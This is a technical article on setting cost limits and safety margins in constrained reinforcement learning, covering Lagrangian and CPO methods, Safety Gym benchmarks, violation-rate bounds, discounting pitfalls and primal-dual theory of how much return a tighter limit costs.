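# Choosing cost thresholds in safe reinforcement learning when violations are expected

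## Constrained reinforcement learning and the meaning of a cost limit

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that earn more reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which counts harmful or risky events. The aim is to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the cost under a limit. Engineers use this setup for robots, vehicles and power systems, where some bad events are tolerable if they stay rare enough.

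The natural choice for the cost limit in training is the level that the finished system must respect. But trained systems often exceed the limit used in training, so practitioners are tempted to set a lower one. Whether that helps depends on how the training algorithm uses the limit.

### A robot among hazards

In one example task, a small robot moves across a flat floor to a goal, and each time it arrives, a new goal appears somewhere else. The robot earns reward for moving towards the goal and a bonus for reaching it. Circles on the floor mark hazard zones, and each time step the robot spends inside one adds a cost of 1. The attempt ends after 1,000 steps, and a new one begins with a new random layout.

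Each such attempt is called an episode. The policy is the rule that turns sensor readings into the next movement. In current work it is almost always a neural network with some randomness in its choices. The total reward of an episode is its return, and the total cost is its episode cost. Layouts differ, so the same policy may have an episode cost of 0 in one episode and 60 in the next. The policy's expected cost, J_C, is the average episode cost over many episodes, and J_R is the average return. The quickest way to a goal often crosses a hazard zone, so increasing J_R often increases J_C.

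The standard formal description is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It consists of the possible states and actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a distribution of starting states, a reward function, a cost function and a limit d. The problem is then:

maximise J_R(π) over policies π, subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

A policy that meets the condition is feasible, and whether it does can depend on how costs are added up. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) defines J_C with discounting, so a cost t steps into the future is multiplied by γ^t, for some γ just below 1. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) adds up costs over the whole episode without discounting. With γ = 0.99, a steady cost of 0.025 per step over 1,000 steps comes to about 2.5 with discounting and 25 without. To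 compare costs with a log of collisions, an operator needs the undiscounted total.

Ray and colleagues object to replacing the constraint with a fixed penalty for each hazard step, because a designer cannot check beforehand which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. Achiam and colleagues had this problem with a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a circle. A penalty weight of 1 produced policies with very high costs, and a weight of 5 produced policies that never learned to earn any reward. A limit is at least expressed in units that engineers can debate, such as hazard steps per episode.

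### How the limit enters training

The most common training method turns the constraint back into a penalty, but lets the algorithm adjust the weight. It works on the Lagrangian,

J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d),

where λ ≥ 0, the Lagrange multiplier, is the price of one unit of cost in units of reward. The algorithm runs the current policy for a batch of episodes, measures the average cost, and changes the price:

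λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)),

where η is a step size. It then improves the policy on reward minus λ times cost, and repeats. When the policy improvement comes from PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard algorithm that nudges a neural network towards better-than-average actions), the combination goes by the name PPO-Lagrangian.

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start from λ = 1 with η = 0.035. Here are three updates with those values, a limit of 25, and made-up batch costs of 45, 33 and 21:

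| Update | Average cost | J_C − d | Change in λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | +20 | +0.70 | 1.70 |
| 2 | 33 | +8 | +0.28 | 1.98 |
| 3 | 21 | −4 | −0.14 | 1.84 |

By the third update the cost is under the limit, but λ has hardly come down because it is a running total of past excess. Bringing it back to 1 would take six more batches at a cost of 21. The max(0, …) keeps λ from going negative, since a negative λ would reward the robot for sitting in hazards.

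In the table's example, the only direct effect of lowering d from 25 to 20 is to add 0.175 to every change in λ. With the same three costs, λ would end at about 2.37 and still be rising.

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), introduced by Achiam and colleagues, carries no multiplier over from one update to the next. At each update, CPO uses the latest episodes to predict how return and cost would change for nearby policies, meaning those whose statistical distance from the current policy is under a cap δ. It then moves to the one with the best predicted return among those with predicted cost within d. If no nearby policy meets the limit, CPO takes a step chosen only to lower cost. Expected discounted cost after an update is guaranteed to be at most d + √(2δ)·γε/(1−γ)², where ε is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from following the new policy for one step and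 the old one afterwards. This guarantee is weak at ordinary settings. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the extra term is about 1,400ε. If cost is at most 1 per step, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so the bound rules nothing out once ε passes roughly 0.07.

### The benchmarks and their limit of 25

Most measurements of how these methods behave come from two suites of simulated tasks. The older is OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which has three robots: Point, which turns and drives on a plane; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. Each robot can be given one of three tasks: driving to goals, pressing the right buttons, or pushing a box to a target. Each combination of robot and task comes in three levels, with no obstacles, some, or many, and the two levels with obstacles give 18 environments with a constraint. The obstacles include hazard zones, fragile vases,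 fixed pillars and moving objects. The example of the robot among hazards is PointGoal1, the Point robot on the goal task at the middle level, without the one vase that stands on the floor and does not count towards the cost.

In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the suite on physics software that is still updated. They added two robots, Racecar and Ant, and more tasks, including velocity tasks that reward a simulated walker for moving fast, subject to a speed constraint. Goal episodes still stop at 1,000 steps, according to the documentation. The group also published implementations of 16 algorithms, and many later studies compare their results with the group's.

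Ray and colleagues deliberately left the cost limit out of the environments for the human designer to set, so the hazards and robots do not determine it. They used d = 25 in all their own constrained experiments, which allows a robot to do something unsafe on 2.5% of its steps. Ji and colleagues kept this limit, and it has become customary.

A cost limit of 25 is much stricter in some tasks than in others. When Ji and colleagues trained PPO on reward alone, its average episode cost was 48 on PointGoal1 and 399 on the Car robot's button task. Meeting the limit therefore means cutting the cost by about half on PointGoal1 and by 94% on the button task. Spoor and colleagues complain that people often pick the limit arbitrarily, and they recommend testing PointGoal1 with limits of both 15 and 40.

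### Three numbers behind one letter

In these benchmark papers, d is both the limit the algorithm trains against and the standard for judging the result. Outside a benchmark, these can be different numbers. A regulator, a customer or an engineering analysis sets the required limit, b, which is the cost level the deployed policy has to respect. The practitioner chooses the training limit, d, that the algorithm uses. The difference κ = b − d is the margin.

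The third number, the lowest reachable cost c_min, is the smallest expected cost that any policy in the class being trained can achieve. It is determined by the task and the policy class rather than chosen. The class matters because a network without hazard sensors cannot avoid some hazards that a network with them can. If half of all episodes begin with the robot inside a hazard zone that takes 12 steps to leave, c_min is at least 6 for any policy class.

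In the benchmark goal tasks, c_min seems to be close to zero because the robot can stay put. On the harder Doggo goal task, several algorithms in the comparison by Ji and colleagues had an average cost of exactly 0 but returns under 0.1, while unconstrained PPO had a return of 42. So a limit can be well above c_min and still allow no policy worth deploying.

With these numbers apart, the complaint that a limit is "tighter than achievable" turns out to cover three situations.

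A training limit below b can be achievable but greatly reduce return. In experiments by Spoor and colleagues on PointGoal1, PPO-Lagrangian with d = 10 averaged a cost of 9.1 over ten training runs, but its return was 6.6, compared with 22.8 at a limit of 25. If b is 25, a practitioner who trains at 10 gets a compliant policy but loses about 70% of the return.

In other cases a policy that meets d exists, but the algorithm fails to find it. Spoor and colleagues also trained on PointGoal1 at the same limit of 10 with a modified multiplier update, which responds to the current size of the violation as well as to the running total. This version ended at a cost of 27.5, even though the basic update had shown that the limit was reachable. A likely cause is that they tried only one setting for the modified update, with gains of just 0.0001. The remedy in such cases is better tuning, longer training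 or another algorithm.

Finally, d is infeasible if it is below c_min. For the robot that sometimes starts inside a hazard, c_min = 6, so if d = 4, the excess J_C − d is always at least 2. With η = 0.035, the multiplier then grows by at least 0.07 at every update, without bound. Reward counts for less and less in the objective, and training drifts towards whatever policy has the lowest cost, whether or not it is useful. Raising d solves the problem if b is 25, but if b is below 6, no training limit will help, and the task or the robot has to change.

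A single training run does not easily separate the last two situations. In both, the cost stays above d while λ keeps rising.

### Why policies end up over the limit

Some overshoot is expected even when d is comfortably reachable, partly because of the delay visible in the table of updates. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) describe overshoot and oscillation as inherent to the way the multiplier learns. They add that convergence proofs for Lagrangian methods rely on λ changing more slowly than the policy, which implies that many policies will violate the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

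Common settings lengthen the delay. Ji and colleagues start λ at 0.001 and update it with Adam, an optimiser that moves a parameter by about its learning rate (0.035 here) per update as long as the direction stays the same. λ therefore needs nearly 30 updates to reach 1. With one update per batch of 20,000 steps, the robot trains for more than half a million steps while hazards are still lightly penalised. A multiplier that has settled can also become too small if the robot's behaviour changes late in training. In an experiment by Achiam and colleagues, a four-legged robot trained with a Lagrangian method stayed roughly within its cost limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run and its cost rose sharply.

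Delay explains violations during training better than violations by the final policy, because its effect should fade if training goes on long enough. Sampling error persists because each batch of 20,000 steps contains only 20 full episodes. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 30 (a made-up but unremarkable figure), the batch average has a standard error of about 6.7. A policy with a true expected cost of 30 will then show an average below 25 in more than a fifth of batches, and each time the algorithm will lower λ when it should raise it. Even a policy with an expected cost of exactly 25 may exceed 25 in half of its episodes, since the constraint applies only to the average.

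The size of the overshoot varies widely in practice. On PointGoal1 with a limit of 25, the PPO-Lagrangian implementation of Ji and colleagues ended at 37.6, while an older public implementation they ran for comparison ended at about 19. Results for CPO also conflict. It tracked the limit closely in the original experiments of Achiam and colleagues, but across the 18 Safety Gym environments, Ray and colleagues found that its excess over the limit was 59% of that of unconstrained PPO, compared with under 3% for PPO-Lagrangian. They attribute this to approximation errors in harder environments, though they had also left out a component of the original method that made it more cautious. On PointGoal1 in the newer suite, the order was reversed, with CPO ending at 27.4 and PPO-Lagrangian at 37.6. Overshoot therefore depends on both the implementation and the task, and a margin that suits one codebase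 may be too small or needlessly large in another.

The component that Ray and colleagues left out was an early way of deliberately tightening the constraint. Achiam and colleagues recommended building in a "factor of safety", which they did by inflating the cost and leaving the limit unchanged. At each step they added a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state soon, so the algorithm constrained a number higher than the true cost. This generally improved compliance with the true limit, although CPO came close to complying without it. Spoor and colleagues, who saw large differences between runs of the same method, still ask whether practitioners should train against stricter limits than they need.

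## Turning a safety requirement into a limit on average cost

Safety requirements often apply to single episodes. For example, an operator might accept up to 25 hazard steps in an episode and want no more than 5% of episodes to exceed that. The required limit is then b = 25, and the violation rate, the share of episodes whose cost exceeds b, must be at most 5%. A standard constrained algorithm takes a training limit d on average cost but not a limit on the violation rate, so someone has to work out which average cost corresponds to a 5% violation rate.

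### One average, many violation rates

In an invented example, one policy has an episode cost of 26 in 96% of episodes and 0 in the rest. Its average of 24.96 satisfies d = 25, yet it violates the required limit in 96% of episodes. A second policy has an episode cost of 1,000 in 2.5% of episodes and 0 in the rest. Its average is exactly 25 and its violation rate is 2.5%, so it would pass the operator's test. But in its bad episodes the robot spends all 1,000 steps in a hazard, while the first policy never exceeds the limit by more than one step.

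Trained policies also differ widely. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained several methods on Safety-Gymnasium with a limit of 25, five times each, and ran every final policy for 1,000 episodes. Four of their results have almost the same average cost:

| Task | Average cost | Violation rate | Average cost of a violating episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer (speed limit) | 24.1 | 0.0% | – |
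| PointCircle2 (fast circling inside a boundary) | 25.4 | 14.1% | 126.1 |
| CarGoal1 (driving to goals) | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Ant (speed limit) | 24.8 | 39.5% | 27.6 |

The Ant policies violate the limit most often, but typically by less than three steps. The PointCircle2 policies violate it about a third as often, but by about 100 steps. On the goal, button and push tasks, the policies that Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained with an ordinary constraint on average cost had violation rates between 28% and 52%.

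### What a lower limit guarantees

Episode cost C is never negative, and this alone gives a guarantee. Every violating episode contributes more than b to the average, so b times the violation rate cannot exceed the average cost. If the average is at most d, then

P(C > b) ≤ d/b.

This is Markov's inequality. When d = b, the bound on the violation rate is 100%, and guaranteeing a rate of at most 5% with b = 25 requires a training limit of 1.25. The first invented policy shows that a policy can come close to the bound, but most are far below it. For the CarGoal1 policies in the table, the bound is 98% and the measured rate is 36.4%.

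Knowing the standard deviation s of the episode cost permits a higher limit. Write m for the average cost and t = b − m for its distance below the required limit. For any u ≥ 0, an episode with C ≥ m + t also has (C − m + u)² ≥ (t + u)². Applying Markov's inequality to the square gives a bound of (s² + u²)/(t + u)², which is smallest at u = s²/t. The result is Cantelli's inequality:

P(C ≥ m + t) ≤ s²/(s² + t²).

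For a 5% violation rate, t must be √19 ≈ 4.36 standard deviations. If s = 5, t is about 21.8 and d is about 3.2. If the costs also follow a normal distribution, 1.645 standard deviations are enough, and d can be about 16.8.

| What the engineer assumes, with b = 25 | d for 5% violations | d for 1% violations |
|---|---|---|
| Costs are not negative | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Standard deviation is 5 | 3.2 | below zero |
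| Standard deviation is 5, costs are normal | 16.8 | 13.4 |

All three rows also assume that the final policy's average really is at most d, which training often fails to achieve.

A standard deviation of 5 is low for the benchmark tasks. In the CarGoal1 row of the earlier table, 36.4% of episodes average 46.0, so the others must average about 12.0. The gap between these averages is enough to make the standard deviation at least 16. With a standard deviation that large, even the normal formula gives a negative d.

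A lower limit may still work, because the standard deviation of 16 comes from policies trained at d = 25, and training at a lower one produces different policies. Suppose cost comes from separate trips through hazards, each lasting 12 steps, and the number of trips per episode follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events. At an average cost of 25, the standard deviation is 17.3, and 35% of episodes contain three or more trips, which is a violation. With s fixed at 17.3, the normal formula gives d = −3.5. But fewer trips also reduce the spread, so in this model an average cost of 9.8 brings the violation rate down to 5%.

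Lowering the average cost also may not shrink the spread. A policy may avoid many brief, harmless hazard crossings but keep a few disastrous episodes, which lowers its average but barely changes its violation rate. The values from the inequalities are therefore starting points. An engineer trains with one, measures the violation rate (with a confidence bound) and adjusts the threshold, much as process-control researchers tune their back-offs to a target probability.

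### A policy that counts its damage

Lowering d can be an inefficient way to reduce violations even when the task is fully known. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a decision problem that has one state and two actions. Going left earns 1 unit of reward, does 1 unit of damage and returns to the same state. Going right ends the episode. The required limit is 5 units of damage.

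If the damage has to stay within 5 with probability one, the best policy goes left five times and then right, earning 5 in every episode. If only the average damage has to stay within c, Castellano and colleagues' optimal policy goes left with probability c/(1 + c) at every step, so it makes c left moves on average. At c = 5 this policy also earns 5 on average, but it exceeds 5 units of damage whenever its first six moves are all left, which happens with probability (5/6)⁶, or 33%.

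To bring that probability down to 5%, c has to fall to 1.54. The average reward also falls to 1.54, which is 69% less than with the policy that counts to five.

The counting policy has an average damage of 5, so the average constraint permits it. But it has to remember how many times it has moved left, because the state looks the same before the first left move and after the fifth. A policy that reacts only to the state cannot stop on time, and the only such policy that never exceeds 5 always goes right and earns nothing. Castellano and colleagues therefore add the remaining damage budget to the state. For each action, they compute the smallest budget guaranteed to cover all later damage if later choices are as safe as possible, and they forbid the action if the remaining budget is smaller than that.

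This computation requires knowing which transitions are possible and which cause damage, but not their probabilities, so it needs comparatively little data. With 100 states, 4 actions and a probability of at least 1% for every possible transition, their formula requires about 1,600 samples of each action in each state for the result to be right with 99% confidence. The drawback is that every possible transition counts, however rare. If a gust of wind can always push a drone into a wall, no policy satisfies a constraint to avoid collisions with probability one.

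### Penalising only the excess

Moghimi and Ávila Pires extend the running budget to neural-network policies. The budget starts at b, falls by the cost of each step, and enters the network as an extra input. They also constrain the average excess, E[max(C − b, 0)], instead of the average cost. With b = 25, an episode with a cost of 24 contributes nothing to this average, and an episode with a cost of 40 contributes 15. The Lagrange multiplier rises when the average excess is above a tolerance of one millionth and falls when it is below. Because the average excess depends on the whole distribution of future costs, a second network estimates that distribution as 100 quantiles.

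Hazard steps are counted in whole numbers, so every violation has an excess of at least 1, and the violation rate cannot be higher than the average excess. Training to reduce the average excess therefore lowers an upper bound on the violation rate, and it also limits severity. Of the two invented policies, the one that nearly always costs 26 has an average excess of 0.96, and the one that occasionally costs 1,000 has an average excess of 24.4. The first policy therefore ranks better on average excess, even though it violates the limit far more often.

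The comparison uses CarGoal1 with a limit of 25. Some versions start each training episode with a random budget between 0 and 30, so that a single policy can later run at any limit in that range.

| Constraint | Return | Average cost | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% |
| Average cost, budget as input | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% |
| Average cost, budget as input, random budgets | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% |
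| Excess, budget as input, random budgets | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% |
| Excess, budget as input | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% |

Giving the network its remaining budget does not help by itself, since the second row is no better than the first. The violation rate drops when the constraint changes. Lowering it from 29.2% to 0.7% reduces the return by 18%, which seems worthwhile if the requirement is strict. But neither excess version can be set to a 5% violation rate. Both are trained toward zero violations, and the rate they reach depends on how training goes, so an operator who needs 5% still has to adjust the budget and measure again.

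On Ant, policies trained with the excess constraint violated the limit more often than those trained with a plain average constraint (39.5% of episodes compared with 25.7%), but their violating episodes had a lower average cost (27.6 compared with 42.3). Moghimi and Ávila Pires watched the velocity policies and report that these tend to use up the budget early by running too fast and then slow down. Such a policy finishes very close to its limit, and small errors carry it over. A modest margin below the limit is the obvious remedy, and on this task it doesn't seem to reduce return. With a budget of 15, the same policies had an average cost of 15.7 and a slightly higher return.

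### Estimating the tail during training

Another approach keeps the constraint on average cost and adds a margin that the algorithm recomputes during training. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which above-average episode costs exceed the average. This two-parameter family describes the far tail of many distributions and can be used to estimate a high percentile from few samples. The algorithm adds the chosen percentile of the excess to the average cost and requires the sum to be at most d.

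Suppose that 40% of episodes have an above-average cost and that the fitted distribution has scale 5 and shape 0.2. The 95th percentile of episode cost is then 12.9 above the average, so with d = 25 the average has to stay below 12.1. If training later makes behaviour steadier and the scale falls to 2, the percentile is only 5.2 above the average, so the average can rise to 19.8. The margin therefore adjusts to the spread of costs, unlike the fixed values from the inequalities.

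Gao and colleagues tested this on top of CPO with six training runs per task. On the goal and circle tasks, average cost fell below 25 and stayed there, while plain CPO ended above the limit on PointGoal1. When they replaced the fitted margin with a constant one, the policies still met the limit but got lower returns. Their claim of zero constraint violations refers to the average-cost curves. For single episodes, they report only a score that divides return by the share of violating episodes during training and then rescales it across methods. On PointGoal1, their method scores 0.275 and CPO scores 0.175, but the difference could come from higher return, fewer violations or both. The fit in the main experiments used only 20 samples, which is few for estimating a 95th percentile.

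### Constraining the probability itself

The most literal translation of the operator's requirement is a chance constraint, such as P(C > b) ≤ 0.05. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) extend their theory to such constraints and train policies for a humanoid robot and a small drone. They do not train on the probability itself, however, because doing so "tends to stall learning". They suspect that the signal is too sparse. Each episode counts only as safe or unsafe, no matter how close its cost is to b.

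For a robot that should never leave a safe region, Mestres and colleagues instead limit the expected number of unsafe steps per episode to δ, the acceptable probability of an unsafe episode. An unsafe episode contains at least one unsafe step, so by Markov's inequality its probability is also at most δ. The bound is as conservative here as before. If every fall keeps the humanoid outside the safe region for 50 steps, an average of 0.1 unsafe steps per episode allows falls in only 0.2% of episodes, although the requirement would have allowed 10%. Mestres and colleagues also smooth the cost so that it rises as the robot nears the edge of the region, which provides a training signal before a violation occurs.

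On a squatting task, their method had a smaller share of episodes with at least one violation than CPO and PPO-Lagrangian over five training runs. PPO with a fixed penalty did about as well, but only after they had found the right penalty weight for the task. These comparisons don't test the chance constraint itself.

### Choosing between a lower limit and a tail constraint

Some requirements are about averages. If hazard steps wear out a wheel, the total wear over a thousand episodes determines when the wheel needs replacing, however that wear is distributed across the episodes. In that case, d can start at b minus any margin needed for overshoot.

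For a requirement on single episodes, a lower d is sometimes as good as a tail constraint. On PointGoal1, the excess constraint with random budgets and a limit of 25 gave a return of 25.4 at an average cost of 12.0. Moghimi and Ávila Pires also trained a version on average cost, which with a limit of 5 gave the same return at an average cost of 12.6. They report violation rates only at 25, so the tails may still differ. An engineer would also need trial and error to find that a limit of 5 produces an average of 12.6. On the more cluttered PointGoal2, the excess constraint gave a return of 10.2, against 7.8 for the version trained on average cost. Their average costs were about the same, but the latter's varied a great deal between runs.

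The case for a tail constraint is stronger when the acceptable violation rate is very low. On PointGoal1, policies trained on the excess with a fixed budget of 25 had a violation rate of 0.9% and a return of 23.3. Their average cost was 1.9, not far above the limit of 1.25 that Markov's inequality requires to guarantee a violation rate of at most 5%. Constraining the average directly worked badly. With a limit of 0, the average-cost version had a return of 1.9 and an average cost of 3.3, though a limit of 0 is stricter than the 1.25 required. The fixed-budget excess version also collapsed, to a return of 1.6, when its budget was 0 and every hazard step counted as excess. This suggests that the advantage comes from leaving harmless episodes unpenalised, so that the robot can occasionally pass briefly through a hazard while it learns to avoid long stays.

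A budget input also requires the deployed robot to measure its own cost as it runs, which it cannot do if the cost counts contacts and the robot cannot detect them. Lowering d or using the fitted margin of Gao and colleagues requires cost measurements only during training.

### Discounted and undiscounted limits

Every calculation so far uses the undiscounted sum of costs over the episode, but CPO constrains discounted cost. At γ = 0.99, a total cost of 25 spread evenly over 1,000 steps has a discounted value of about 2.5. An engineer who sets d = 25 as the limit on discounted cost therefore allows about 250 hazard steps per episode instead of the intended 25.

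For a cost spread evenly over T steps, the conversion is

discounted limit = undiscounted limit × (1 − γᵀ) / (T(1 − γ)).

| Discount factor γ | Discounted equivalent of 25 over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.5 |
| 0.995 | 5.0 |
| 0.999 | 15.8 |

The mistake is easy to make from published formulas. Gao and colleagues, for instance, define cumulative cost with discounting and use a threshold of 25 for episodes of up to 1,000 steps. Anyone who rebuilds the method from those definitions has to check whether the 25 applies to the discounted or the undiscounted sum. Some implementations, such as the PPO-Lagrangian baseline of Mestres and colleagues, instead limit the average cost per step, so a threshold of 25 per 1,000 steps becomes 0.025.

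Even the correct conversion is reliable only if the cost is spread evenly over the episode. With γ = 0.99, 25 hazard steps have a discounted cost of 22 at the start of an episode and about 0.001 at the end. A robot could avoid hazards for the first 367 steps, stay in one for the remaining 633, and still meet a discounted limit of 2.5.

Discounting weakens probability guarantees in the same way. Mestres and colleagues prove that when their constraint uses discounted cost, the bound on the probability of an unsafe episode grows from δ to δκ, where κ = (1 − γᵀ)/(T(1 − γ)γᵀ⁻¹) for an episode of T steps. (This κ is a correction factor, unrelated to the margin.) They trained with γ = 0.99. A humanoid episode has 500 steps, so κ is about 30, and with δ = 0.1 the bound is about 3. For the drone, with 1,000 steps and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 115. Probabilities never exceed 1, so neither bound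 guarantees anything. Dividing the allowance for unsafe steps by κ would restore the guarantee, but at these settings it would cut already cautious allowances to about a thirtieth for the humanoid and a two-thousandth for the drone.

It is simpler to discount only where learning needs it. Moghimi and Ávila Pires discount the network's predictions of future cost but keep the running budget as an undiscounted sum, and a version with a discounted budget performed much worse. In PPO-Lagrangian, the engineer can do the equivalent by comparing d with undiscounted episode costs when updating λ. With CPO, the engineer can convert the limit using the formula, measure the resulting policy's undiscounted episode costs, and lower the discounted limit if those costs are too high.

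## What theory says a tighter limit costs and guarantees

A margin costs return even when the training algorithm works perfectly, because a lower limit rules out some of the better policies. Let V(d) be the best return that any policy can achieve under the limit d:

V(d) = max J_R(π) over policies π with J_C(π) ≤ d.

The graph of V against d is the return–cost frontier. Training with a margin κ lowers the best possible return from V(b) to V(b − κ), so the return lost depends on how steep the frontier is between b − κ and b.

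### Mixing policies

Suppose that a robot has only three policies available.

| Policy | Return | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 30 | 60 |
| Moderate | 22 | 25 |
| Slow | 5 | 8 |

With d = 20, only the slow policy meets the limit by itself. But the operator can choose a policy at random before each episode, running the moderate policy with probability 12/17 and the slow one otherwise. This mixture has an expected cost of exactly 20 and a return of 17.

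The same trick works for any two policies. If π₁ is the best policy at limit d₁ and π₂ is the best at d₂, running π₁ in a share μ of episodes and π₂ in the rest gives an expected cost of at most μd₁ + (1 − μ)d₂. The best policy at that intermediate limit must do at least as well as the mixture, so

V(μd₁ + (1 − μ)d₂) ≥ μV(d₁) + (1 − μ)V(d₂).

A function with this property is concave, so each extra unit of permitted cost adds at most as much return as the unit before it. In the example, V rises by 1 per unit between limits of 8 and 25, and by 8/35 (about 0.23) per unit between 25 and 60. Lowering the limit from 50 to 45 reduces return by about 1.1, while lowering it from 25 to 20 reduces return by 5. No policy or mixture can meet a limit below 8.

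Concavity can also be proved without the coin toss. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) does this using occupation measures, which record how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later steps discounted. Return and cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies. The average of two achievable occupation measures is also achievable, so a single policy that randomises its action in each state can have the same return and cost as the coin toss.

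### The multiplier as a price

For each Lagrange multiplier λ, let D(λ) be the highest value of J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d) over all policies. D(λ) is never below V(d), because the second term never lowers the value of a policy that meets the limit. Paternain and colleagues prove that the smallest D(λ) equals V(d) if rewards are bounded and at least one policy satisfies the limit strictly (Slater's condition). The λ at this minimum is the optimal multiplier, λ*. When d = 20, λ* is 1, so the fast policy scores −10 and the other two score 17, which equals V(20).

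Now change the limit to d′ and keep λ*. Every policy's score changes by λ*(d′ − d), and so

V(d′) ≤ V(d) + λ*(d′ − d).

A line with slope λ* therefore touches the frontier at d and never passes below it, so λ* is the slope of the frontier at that point. *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (2024) proves the same relation for constrained learning in general. At a corner such as d = 25, λ* can be any value between 0.23 and 1.

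Applying the inequality once at b and once at b − κ brackets the price of a margin:

λ*(b) · κ ≤ V(b) − V(b − κ) ≤ λ*(b − κ) · κ.

With b = 30 and κ = 10, the multipliers in the example are 0.23 and 1, so the loss must be between 2.3 and 10, and it is in fact 6.1. An engineer who has trained at b can therefore find the minimum loss from adding a margin by multiplying the margin by the multiplier at b, if the multiplier has settled and the policy is close to the best one for it. Both conditions are large assumptions for a neural network.

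When the limit is infeasible, the dual problem has no optimal multiplier. At d = 6, the slow policy scores 5 − 2λ, and the other two policies' scores fall even faster as λ grows. D(λ) therefore decreases without bound, so the multiplier never settles.

### Bounding the loss before training

The reward lost by tightening the limit can also be bounded from above without training a multiplier. The bound requires one policy π_s, such as an existing hand-written controller, whose cost J_C(π_s) is strictly below the limit d. The difference ζ = d − J_C(π_s) is called the Slater gap.

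To lower the limit from d to d − κ, take the best policy at d and run π_s instead in a share κ/ζ of episodes. Each such replacement lowers the cost by at least ζ relative to the limit, so the mixture's expected cost is at most d − κ. It gives up the difference in return between the two policies in the same share of episodes. The best policy at the lower limit is at least as good as this mixture, and therefore

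V(d) − V(d − κ) ≤ κ · (V(d) − J_R(π_s)) / ζ, for κ ≤ ζ.

A margin of κ lowers the return by at most κ times the safe policy's return shortfall divided by the Slater gap. At d = 25, with the slow policy as π_s, the shortfall and the gap are both 17, so a margin of 5 lowers the return by at most 5, which is also the true loss. At d = 50, the slow policy gives a bound of 2.7, and the moderate policy gives 1.1, which is again exact. Using the best safe policy available therefore gives a tighter bound, even if its gap is smaller.

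The same fraction is an upper limit on the optimal multiplier, λ*. *Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Ying, Guo and colleagues, 2022) and *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) both rely on this limit. *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which concerns training from a fixed dataset, has a normalised version, in which λ* is at most 1/φ if the gap is a fraction φ of the largest possible discounted total.

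Tightening the limit by a margin κ shrinks the gap from ζ to ζ − κ, which raises the upper bound on λ*. Several of the theorems below therefore require κ to be at most ζ/2.

Before training, V(d) is unknown, so an engineer has to replace the shortfall with a cruder value, usually the largest possible return. This substitution is harmless when the gap is wide, but it makes the bound too loose to be useful when d is close to c_min, because no policy's gap can exceed d − c_min. In the three-policy example, c_min is 8 and the largest return is 30.

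| Limit d | Largest possible gap | Bound on return lost per unit of margin | True loss per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 42 | 0.7 | 0.23 |
| 25 | 17 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 15 | 1 |
| 8.5 | 0.5 | 60 | 1 |

At d = 8.5, the largest feasible margin is 0.5. The bound allows a loss of 30, the whole return, but the true loss is 0.5. Knowing the exact shortfall would fix the bound here because this frontier consists of straight segments. On a curved frontier, the loss per unit of margin can itself become very large. If V(d) = 10√(d − 8), a small margin reduces return by about 5 per unit of margin at d = 9 and 50 per unit at d = 8.01.

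### How a margin cancels learning error

So far the algorithm has been perfect. A real one learns from a finite number of episodes, and its policies exceed their training limit by some amount along the way. Suppose that theory limits the total excess over d, across K episodes, to E(K). If d = b − κ, every episode has an extra allowance of κ before it counts against b, so the total excess over b is at most

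E(K) − Kκ.

Setting the margin κ to E(K)/K makes this zero. For problems with finitely many states and actions, E(K) typically grows like √K, so the margin can shrink like 1/√K. For example, if E(K) = 200√K, the margin is 2 for 10,000 episodes and 0.2 for a million.

By the bound above, the return lost in each episode is at most a constant times κ, so it shrinks as κ does. Over all episodes, this loss adds up to another multiple of √K, the same order as the return the algorithm already loses while it learns. Papers can therefore prove zero violation with lost return growing at the same rate as before, although the constant contains the shortfall divided by the gap and may be very large.

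All the zero-violation proofs below use some form of this argument. They differ in how the margin is chosen and in what prior knowledge they require.

### Fixed margins

*Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) uses one margin throughout training. Its algorithm, CSPDA, needs the Slater gap ζ and a simulator that can sample a next state from any chosen state and action. It draws T samples, updates the multipliers and an estimated occupation measure after each, and computes one policy from the average of the measures.

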